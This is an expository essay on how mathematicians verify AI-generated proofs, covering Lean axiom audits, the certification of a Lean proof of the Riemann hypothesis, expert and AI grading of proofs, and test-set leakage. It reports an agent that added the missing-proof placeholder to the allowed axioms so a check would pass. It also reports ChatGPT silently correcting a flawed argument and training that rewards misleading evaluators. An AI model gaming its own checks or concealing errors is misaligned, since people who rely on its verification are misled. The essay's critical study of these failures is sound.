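Lean uses the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, but searching the code for that word doesn't always reveal the gap. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, had three small AI models attempt 659 problems from a university mathematics competition. In one setting, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had 128 attempts at each problem and produced proofs for 44 of them. All 44 compiled and passed a search for the placeholder. But Lean treats a missing proof as an extra axiom, and when Vamshi and Yang listed the axioms behind each proof, 19 of the 44 depended on that axiom. Many of the suspicious proofs used a search command that sometimes left a placeholder without the usual notice.

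The figure of 19 of 44, or 43%, comes from one model in one setting. When the same model wrote whole proofs without the search method, 8 of 18 failed the audit, and Vamshi and Yang found no proofs from the other two models that failed it. The result still shows why people should always list the axioms a proof uses.

A proof can also rest on an axiom that its author deliberately added. Lean will list that axiom too, but the reader needs to know which axioms to allow, and an AI agent may be able to change the list of allowed axioms. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing a large formal proof when an automatic check of the axioms failed. The agent added the placeholder to the list of expected axioms so that the check would pass. An audit detected the change 14 minutes later. This was the only recorded case in the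 project, but it shows that whoever writes a proof should not control how it is checked.

With Comparator, the reader, or someone the reader trusts, writes a challenge file that states the theorem and has a placeholder for the proof. The author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. According to Lean's reference manual, the two statements must match exactly, including every definition they use, and the proof may use only the permitted axioms.

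An author who secretly redefined "prime" or the plus sign would fail the comparison. In the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the Lean community's online forum, one participant recommended challenge files that import nothing outside Mathlib, because they provide a clear target.

Comparator settles Buzzard's third question, and running it with several kernels helps with the fourth. Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file states the theorem people meant. If someone put the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the challenge file, comparator would check the solution for that version.

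### Correct code and a wrong argument

AI companies often publish a formal proof alongside a written one, and it is tempting to treat the code as a check on the text. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a simple example to show why this can fail. The theorem is that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They wrote a wrong proof that relies on this factorization:

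$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

The proof then says that both factors are nonnegative. At $x = 0$, however, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, and the factor $x - 1$ is negative. They asked ChatGPT-6 to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization:

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)^2(x+1)$$

The first factor is a square, and the second is nonnegative when $x \ge -1$. So the theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is wrong. Asking for code that compiles had encouraged fixing the error without reporting it. This helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it misleads anyone who takes the code as evidence that the written proof is correct.

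Bastounis and colleagues found larger differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives using derivatives of another function up to four orders higher. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to use the printed lemma cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

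These differences don't threaten the main theorem, because its formal proof depends on the lemmas in the code, not those in the paper. The main theorem's own statement does need to match the mathematical claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the formalization took 17 hours, and that in late September comparing the Lean statement with the claim was still part of an unfinished review. They also note that OpenAI's theorem concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, while most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without one, so even a perfect formal statement can be about a different problem from the one a reader has in mind.

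Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, which would make a perfect general translator impossible. This limit matters less in practice than their examples do, because someone reading a particular paper can ask its author what an ambiguous sentence means.

### Checking the Riemann proof

Torres observes that the Riemann proof avoids the problem of a mismatched text because it came without a written proof. On November 20, Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code with an announcement. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the announcement as four pages long. The code states five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four extend it to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

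Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted results the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all the files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. Sutherland confirmed that the five theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and he compared his copy of Mathlib with the official one, byte for byte, to rule out an altered library. Lean's kernel had rechecked every file by about 18:17, and the outside checker nanoda accepted the full proof at 19:05, after running for less than half an hour. Comparator was still running when he updated the page at 22:05.

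The Lean and Mathlib communities published their certification at 13:55 UTC the next day. They wrote that the proof satisfied all four of Buzzard's criteria:

| Question | Answer | Who checked, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Yes. It is the statement already in Mathlib. | Experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it |
| Does the code compile? | Yes, without errors. | Dozens of people, who all obtained the same exported proof |
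| Does it prove that statement? | Yes. | Community members, with comparator and con-leche's comparison mode |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Every checker they report accepted it. | Community members, with Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers |

The first answer was unusually easy because the theorem is famous and Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. With $\zeta$ for the Riemann zeta function and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ for the real part of a complex number $s$, Mathlib's statement amounts to this:

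$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \quad\text{and}\quad s \ne 1, \quad\text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12$$

The hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers, the trivial zeros, which mathematicians have long understood. The condition $s \ne 1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign it a value there. The code writes the trivial zeros as $-2(n+1)$ because $n$ can be 0, the detail that caused the error in the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

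For the third answer, the communities wrote a separate file that contained only this statement and imported only Mathlib. Both comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The proof checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

### An objection to the Riemann proof

J. L. Nielsen objected that the proof was empty. One condition in the code has a name that suggests a geometric property, but by definition it is true of everything. Nielsen concluded that Lean had certified only that the Riemann hypothesis is equal to itself.

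In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) tested this by compiling the code and tracing the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the main theorem depends. These included the empty condition but not a more meaningful version of it elsewhere in the code, so Nielsen had described the code correctly. But the conclusion doesn't follow. If a proof shows that some condition implies the Riemann hypothesis, and the condition always holds, then the hypothesis is true. An empty condition on the way to a result doesn't invalidate the proof, just as stating that 1 = 1 doesn't invalidate a proof that 2 + 3 = 5.

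The empty condition would matter if it were part of the final statement, as it would be if Alpöge had redefined the zeta function. Schiller found that the code uses Mathlib's definition. He also wrote out the Riemann hypothesis in full as a new theorem, and Lean accepted Alpöge's result as a proof of it.

Once a sound kernel has accepted a complete proof, people need to review only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The 17-million-line Riemann proof therefore leaves them less to read than Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. The Riemann statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, while Axiom's depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions.

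### What is left to take on trust

A mathematician who has read none of the Riemann code has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, or read that definition themselves, but does not have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. Apart from expert review, there is good evidence that the definition is correct, because Mathlib also contains proofs of familiar facts about the function, such as $\zeta(2) = \pi^2/6$, that would probably be false if the definition were wrong.

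People also have to trust those who report having run the checks. Many of them worked separately and obtained identical exported files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another full set of checks at the University of Waterloo and links to the scripts so others can repeat them. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Taken alone, their reports are weaker evidence for this reason, because the company behind the proof also made a tool used to check it. But the final verdicts come from separate checking programs, which anyone can run without Claude. Schiller compiled the code in about 52 hours on a 20-core machine, so a determined skeptic with access to a university computer could do the same.

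The remaining assumptions, that the checking software works and that Lean's logic is consistent, apply to any Lean proof checked this way.

Lean's check does not cover explanations that people write afterwards. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with several AI models. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further hypotheses, stated in classical terms, and does not fully prove any of them. A mistake in the guide would not cast doubt on the theorem, but someone would have to find it by reading the guide, because checking Alpöge's code again would not reveal it.

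## How well do people judge a machine-written proof by reading it?

The only way to check Rubinstein's guide is to read it, which is how mathematicians have judged almost every proof in history. Many proofs still have no formal version, including those in more than half of the papers OpenAI released in October. How much to trust them depends on how reliable reading is, and whether it is as reliable for AI-written proofs as for human-written ones.

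### How mathematicians read proofs

In 2012 Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short arguments. The students spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between neighboring lines, apparently to work out why one followed from the other. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was valid.

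A year later Inglis and Alcock, with Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus. It starts from the usual rule for integrating a power of $x$, with the constant chosen for convenience:

$$\int x^k\,dx = \frac{x^{k+1}-1}{k+1} + c \qquad (k \neq -1)$$

The rule does not apply at $k = -1$, where the denominator is zero. But as $k$ approaches −1, the fraction approaches the natural logarithm of $x$, so the argument concludes:

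$$\int x^{-1}\,dx = \ln x + c$$

About 27% of the mathematicians judged this argument to be a valid proof, and 73% judged it invalid. The conclusion is true for positive $x$, but the argument assumes without proof that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is true here but not in general. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers told them about the objection.

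Everyone in the study knew that the theorem was true, so they disagreed only about how much an author may leave out. This disagreement matters more when a theorem is new, because a gap that looks easy to fill may hide a false step.

Mathematicians often don't check published proofs. In a 2014 survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 118 mathematicians at leading American departments said they commonly read published proofs for ideas and methods, not to find errors. They also said they commonly relied on the reputation of the author and the journal, and tried steps on particular examples.

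### The effect of a famous name

In 2009 Inglis and Mejía-Ramos tested how much an author's name matters. They used an argument that the decimal digits of π contain a million sevens in a row, which is unproved but very likely if the digits behave like random ones. Some readers were told that the argument came from Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Others saw no name. Both students and research mathematicians found the argument more persuasive with his name attached. After three experiments, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos concluded that a famous name has an effect only when readers are already unsure about an argument.

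This can be reasonable, since Gowers's opinion about an unproved claim is some evidence, but it's a mistake to count the same evidence twice. If a referee reads a paper less carefully because its author is famous, and others then believe it because a journal accepted it, the journal's approval gives them little evidence beyond the author's reputation. This may be how Daniel Biss's mistaken papers got into top journals.

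### Why good writing is no longer a good sign

Readers also judge a proof by how well its author writes. Terence Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that bad mathematicians used to be bad mathematical writers too, because they emphasized the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal." AI models write fluently, use notation correctly and sound confident whether or not they are right.

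Bayes' rule shows what readers have lost. Suppose that 10% of claimed proofs are right, and that 90% of the right ones are well written but only 30% of the wrong ones are. Good writing then raises the chance that a proof is right from 10% to 25%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

If an AI system writes every proof well, good writing is equally common among right and wrong proofs, and the chance stays at 10%. A reader who still takes good writing as a sign of care will accept too many wrong proofs.

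Training models for human approval can make their errors harder for people to spot. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They gave evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 points for computer programs.

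Wen's figures are now an unreliable guide to the size of the effect. In 2025 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported serious bugs that had made the training unrealistic. When they fixed the bugs for one experiment, they no longer found the effect. They still thought that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with an AI judge showed the same problem, so the danger is real.

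### What happened when experts graded AI proofs

The best evidence on how experts read AI proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. In the first round, in February 2026, the team posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to try them. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that a model would produce a confident-sounding solution about 90% of the time. Many people who ran the models lacked the expertise to tell whether a solution was right.

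Specialists also had trouble judging the proofs. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, but experts disagreed about one of Google's. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had also been confident in another of its proofs, which turned out to be wrong, and revised its claim after criticism from experts and other readers. The organizers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proofs second batch of math problems test AI*.

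Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not on the team, described two kinds of error that are easy to miss. A model may cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the team, said that some of the mistakes were ones no human who understood the terms would make. A referee who looks mainly where people usually go wrong could therefore miss them.

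For the second round, the team graded the proofs much as a journal would. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that 30 specialists graded 39 solutions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per solution. The referees did not know which system had written each solution. They had to classify an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction, and as major otherwise. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

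The referees repeatedly noticed that the AI systems proved routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. The systems might justify a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain it. So a long, careful passage was more likely to cover an easy step than a hard one. One solution to a probability problem relied on a lemma that the referees could not find in the cited papers, and they constructed a counterexample to it.

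These proofs were much cheaper to write than to check. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117, or about $12 each, while at least two specialists had to review each solution. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Fields medalist Martin Hairer as saying of AI proofs that "it's actually quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right". The solutions were at most 12 pages long, so the referees' success with them is weak evidence of how well people judge much longer proofs. Because the referees' verdicts were final, the round could not measure how many errors they had missed.

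The third round, whose results came out in October 2026, penalized AI systems for wasting referees' time. *From Solvers to Research* explains that a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank answer or an admittedly partial one scored zero for correctness. The scale ran from −1 to 1. If a right proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the chance that a proof is right is $p$, submitting it earns on average

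$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

points. That is more than zero only if the proof is more likely right than wrong, so the rule rewards systems that can tell when they have failed.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, built by academics, solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. These counts include proofs with small, easily fixed errors. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. In this very small sample, its answers were no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's. Because both the problems and the scoring had changed, we can't use the results to measure how much AI systems had improved since June.

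### How AI graders compare with people

Researchers have also tried using AI to grade proofs, because there are too many for experts to read. Participants in the Ramanujan Challenge sent in 4,802 pages of written proofs. Sorani and colleagues had three AI models grade the 137 proofs submitted for the eight main questions, with and without a pipeline that first ran the submitted code, summarized it and the written proof separately, and compared the summaries. Their percentages imply the following counts for the three models together:

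| Human verdict on the proof | AI verdicts | Called correct without the pipeline | Called correct with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 162 | 116 (72%) | 104 (64%) |
| Partial | 90 | 23 (26%) | 16 (18%) |
| Major issues | 159 | 6 (4%) | 4 (3%) |

The models rarely accepted a badly flawed proof, but without the pipeline they accepted about a quarter of the partial proofs. An incomplete proof with mostly sound steps is harder to recognize as flawed than one that has errors throughout. The pipeline reduced the overall false acceptance rate from 12% to 8%.

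The pipeline also made the models reject more correct proofs, 36% instead of 28%, which is worse for their authors. The gain for someone deciding what to believe was small. When a model called a proof correct, it was right 84% of the time with the pipeline and 80% without it.

The human verdicts may also contain mistakes, because only one person judged each part of a submission and the reviewers used AI summaries and an AI assistant. Some of the disagreements could be human errors, and some of the agreement could come from mistakes that the reviewers' AI tools shared with the AI graders. Sorani and colleagues treated the human verdicts as the answer key, so their figures cannot show whether people or AI models accept wrong proofs more often.

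Other comparisons also find that AI graders are useful but unreliable. In *QEDBench* (2026), a test with university-level proofs, several AI judges gave higher marks than human experts. The largest gap was 0.36, for Meta's older model Llama 4 Maverick, which is large given that human graders gave even the best model's proofs an average of only 0.91. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from papers that authors had withdrawn from a machine learning conference. When given one proof in which reviewers had found a flaw and one they had called correct, the model rated the flawed one as worse 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

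### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with a chapter on each. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on these chapters. None of the reports described an error in a main result that held up under further checking. Sienicki and Sienicki helped organize the project and wrote some of the reports, so their audit isn't an independent assessment of it.

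They sort what a reader can find into four outcomes:

| Outcome | What it means | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | A statement is shown to be false, or a step to be invalid | None remains in a main result |
| Unresolved gap | A necessary step lacks enough justification for others to verify it | Possible in chapter 8 |
| Omission | A missing derivation can be supplied without changing the claim | Chapter 10 calls a calculation "direct" without showing it |
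| Incomplete checking | The reader has not checked deeply enough to judge either way | Parts of chapter 8 |

Without these distinctions, "no errors found" could describe both a proof that someone reconstructed line by line and one that someone skimmed. The mathematicians who judged the calculus argument might have disagreed less if they could have called its missing step an omission. The reports in the audit vary widely in depth. One on chapter 1, for example, confirmed a central constant but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Three of the ten chapters had only one report, and the 18 reports may have come from fewer than 18 reviewers.

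Chapter 8 proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture, an upper bound on the volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. The other found no counterexample but asked for major revisions because several passages were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to average the two recommendations, because one reviewer's approval does not resolve the other's doubts about particular steps.

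In chapter 6, the mistake was the reader's. The chapter concerns games that players play many times at once. Its condition says that the average chance of losing one of the remaining rounds, given that the players have won the rounds in a set $D$, is greater than some number $\delta$:

$$\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i \notin D} \mathbb{P}\left(\overline{W_i} \mid W_D\right) > \delta$$

$W_i$ means that the players win round $i$, and a bar over it means that they don't. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. The resulting objection made sense for the altered formula, and could even support a counterexample to it, but it didn't apply to the actual proof. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

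All ten results also came with formal proofs in Lean, and the project's records list no placeholders in the main ones. If the formal statements are the intended ones, these proofs are much stronger evidence that the theorems are true than the 18 reports of varying depth. The reports are more useful for judging whether the written arguments work and what still needs checking.

### Checking smaller pieces

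A reader can miss an error because the proof is too long to keep in mind. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this by having an AI model rewrite a proof as small modules in ordinary language. Each module includes its assumptions, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the earlier results that module uses are correct.

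One example is an AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first shows that a set never contains both a number and its negative. It later treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, the two statements may be pages apart, but the module puts them side by side.

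Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 solutions from First Proof's second round, in which referees had identified 24 errors. It found 66% of them in a single run, compared with 54% for a model that read each proof as a whole. About three quarters of the objections from either method matched an error on the referees' list, so the method did not find more errors just by objecting more often. But 16 proofs is a small sample. In a larger test on 100 research papers with known errors, which used an older, smaller model, both methods still missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs. A lack of objections from such a model is therefore only weak evidence that a proof is correct.

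*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a proof into small claims and tries to formalize the suspicious ones in Lean. On 200 university-level problems, it correctly identified the first wrong step, or recognized that there wasn't one, 84.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the same kind of model without this help. The system counts a Lean result only if the formal claim keeps the meaning of the written one. If a proof argues from A to B and then from B to C, a Lean proof that A implies C does not show that either step is right.

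Users of such a tool also need to see how it has interpreted each step. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for students that translates each step of their proof into Lean, then shows them in ordinary language what it has checked. A similar display of the formula in chapter 6 might have revealed the missing bar before anyone based an objection on it.

### Testing and reusing a result

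Some errors are easier to find by testing what a proof implies than by following its steps. The First Proof referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma in the probability solution, and the report on chapter 1 of OpenAI's results recalculated the central constant, $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi/e) \approx 0.6044$. A wrong value would have exposed a mistake somewhere in the argument, but the right value is weaker evidence because the estimates around it could still contain errors.

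Other mathematicians test a result more thoroughly when they build on it than when they only read it. OpenAI's third chapter constructs a group that is not sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations cannot approximate it. Francesco Fournier-Facio later used the same mechanism to build further examples, as did Gabor Kun and Andreas Thom in a separate paper, so all three had to understand how it works.

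Sienicki and Sienicki are careful not to overstate how much each follow-up confirms. In chapter 7, OpenAI concludes that a problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of $n^{1/400}$. Z. Song later proved that it is hard even within the much looser factor $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$, for small positive $\epsilon$. If the definitions and assumptions match and Song's proof is right, OpenAI's conclusion follows, even if its own proof contains a mistake. For chapter 8, J. Liu worked out when the two sides of the inequality are equal, which is related to OpenAI's result but does not verify its proof. Liu worked independently of OpenAI's project but also used AI models, including one from OpenAI.

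### Objections that people can check

An unreliable AI reviewer can still be useful if it identifies exactly where each suspected error in a proof occurs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 errors reported by an AI judge, confirming 26 and rejecting three. In the rejected cases, the judge had compared the AI's proof with a more extensive human one and flagged a missing case that the theorem did not require. The experts could settle each report by checking one alleged error in one proof, but this did not show them which errors the judge had missed.

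The same approach works for human proofs. On November 20, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had worked on it for about 12 years, without AI. His former adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, and the two had planned to spend another year improving it before announcing it. Readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours, according to an update by Vakil that Torres quotes.

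The mathematician John Baez collected some of the problems. According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), one important calculation may be wrong and one inference does not follow. The part that should contain the final conclusion has only placeholder text, and the central theorem is neither stated nor proved. Anyone can confirm the last problem by turning to the right page. A specialist can check the other two without reading all 940 pages or trusting the AI model that pointed them out.

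Masullo already knew that the draft contained many errors, so finding some within hours is a much easier test than finding a single subtle mistake in a polished proof. No one knows how many false objections the AI models also raised. Conrad has since said that the manuscript is undergoing major revision.

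## What does a score on a test dataset show?

A sepsis score, unlike a proof, has no steps to check, so doctors have to judge the model that produces it by how often it was right about earlier patients whose outcomes are known.

Testers use a test dataset much as pollsters use a sample of voters. They take random cases from the same source as the ones the system will be used on and count how many it answers correctly. If the sample is representative, the system should do about as well on future cases.

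The test cases have to be new to the system. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* explains that a program could memorize its training data and get every case in it right, but might have to guess on every new case.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system would get a share $a$ of all cases right in the long run, and gets a share $\hat{a}$ of $n$ random test cases right. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on the chance that the two shares differ by $t$ or more:

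$$P\left(|\hat{a}-a| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For a margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, set $t$ to 0.02 and the right-hand side to 0.05, then solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.02^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.0008} \approx 4{,}611$$

If a system gets 90% of 4,611 random cases right, its long-run accuracy is very likely between 88% and 92%. Narrowing the margin from 2 points to 1 takes four times as many cases, about 18,400. The number of cases needed doesn't depend on the system or the size of the population, so a test for a whole country needs no more cases than a test for one hospital, as long as the testers sample from the whole country.

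The cases must also be independent. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 sepsis scores. Fifty such patients would supply about 4,650 scores but evidence about only fifty people.

A margin of 2 points is far too wide for errors that are rare but serious. For these, testers can use a simpler calculation. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 random cases without an error is

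$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or just under 5%. So after 300 cases without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. In general the limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication with some procedure and might be tempted to think that the risk was zero.

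To show that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a single error. With one error, those cases would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300, and the tester would need about 47,000 cases in all, with no more errors, to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Even that rate would be far too high for a long proof. At one wrong line in 10,000, a proof as long as Alpöge's would contain about 1,700 wrong lines, so mathematicians had good reason to check the proof itself instead of relying on Claude's accuracy elsewhere.

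These calculations account only for bad luck in the choice of cases. They assume that the cases are new, that they resemble the ones the system will meet, and that the reference answers are right. Failures of these assumptions often cause much larger errors than luck does.

### Answers that leak into training

Leakage means that a system gets information during development or testing that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. They revised the number of papers to 294 in the version published in 2023, but their running list at Princeton had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 papers that predicted legal decisions, while another found them in 3 of 15 medical papers. The list includes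 only reviews that found errors, so it doesn't show how common leakage is in science as a whole.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the analyses from four political science papers about predicting civil wars. Each paper had reported that complex machine learning models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which let information pass from one to the other. In another, the model used variables that stood in for the outcome it was supposed to predict. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

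They write that nobody could have caught these errors without going through the code and data, because reading the papers was not enough. A hospital that sees only a vendor's summary is in a weaker position than the readers of those papers, because it often has no code to check.

Leakage is harder to rule out for language models, because developers train them on much of the internet and outsiders don't know exactly which parts. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares such a model to a weak student who crammed for the exam. It recommends giving all the models the same extra training on the task before comparing them. This is fairer, but it doesn't show how a model would have scored on questions unlike any it had seen. To measure that, testers need unpublished questions, like those in First Proof and the Ramanujan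 Challenge.

### A second test for ImageNet

Even a test that never leaks can become misleading if developers use it too often. Suppose 100 programs each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. They will get about 50 right on average, but there is an 83% chance that the best of them gets more than 60. Developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score benefit from the same kind of luck. They may also adjust each version in response to the last score, so their models gradually fit that particular test.

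By 2019 researchers had been competing for almost a decade to get the highest score on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores would hold up on 10,000 new images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying online workers to label them under the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much earlier model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

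Chance could explain a difference of only a point or two in a test of that size. Overuse of the old test would have hurt the newest models most, since their developers had had the most opportunity to tune them to it. But the better, mostly newer models lost slightly less than the others. In percentages, the scores roughly followed this line:

$$\text{new score} = 1.11 \times \text{old score} - 20.2$$

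Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. ImageNet models also tend to make the same mistakes, so any one of them is less likely to get a high score by luck.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the main cause of the lower scores was distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and the cases the system is later used on. In this instance, the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers tested the systems on only the easiest images they had collected, the scores almost exactly matched the original ones. Small differences in how people select images can therefore change a score by more than ten points, even when researchers are trying to avoid any difference. A new hospital differs from a developer's test hospitals in many more ways.

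The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new images. The Max Planck Institute's article argues that rankings are the most reliable result of such tests, because they often hold on other datasets while the scores do not. A ranking helps someone choosing between two models, but it is less useful to a doctor deciding whether to act on a warning, because even the best model available may be wrong too often.

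### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Researchers prefer this measure to accuracy for rare conditions because if 7% of patients get sepsis, a program that never predicts it is right 93% of the time.

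Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 18% of the stays (6,971) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). About 12% of the alarms were correct. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the patients an alarm could have helped most.

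Most of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different reference answers. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic counted the patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and did not credit the model with warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals or patients, but did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

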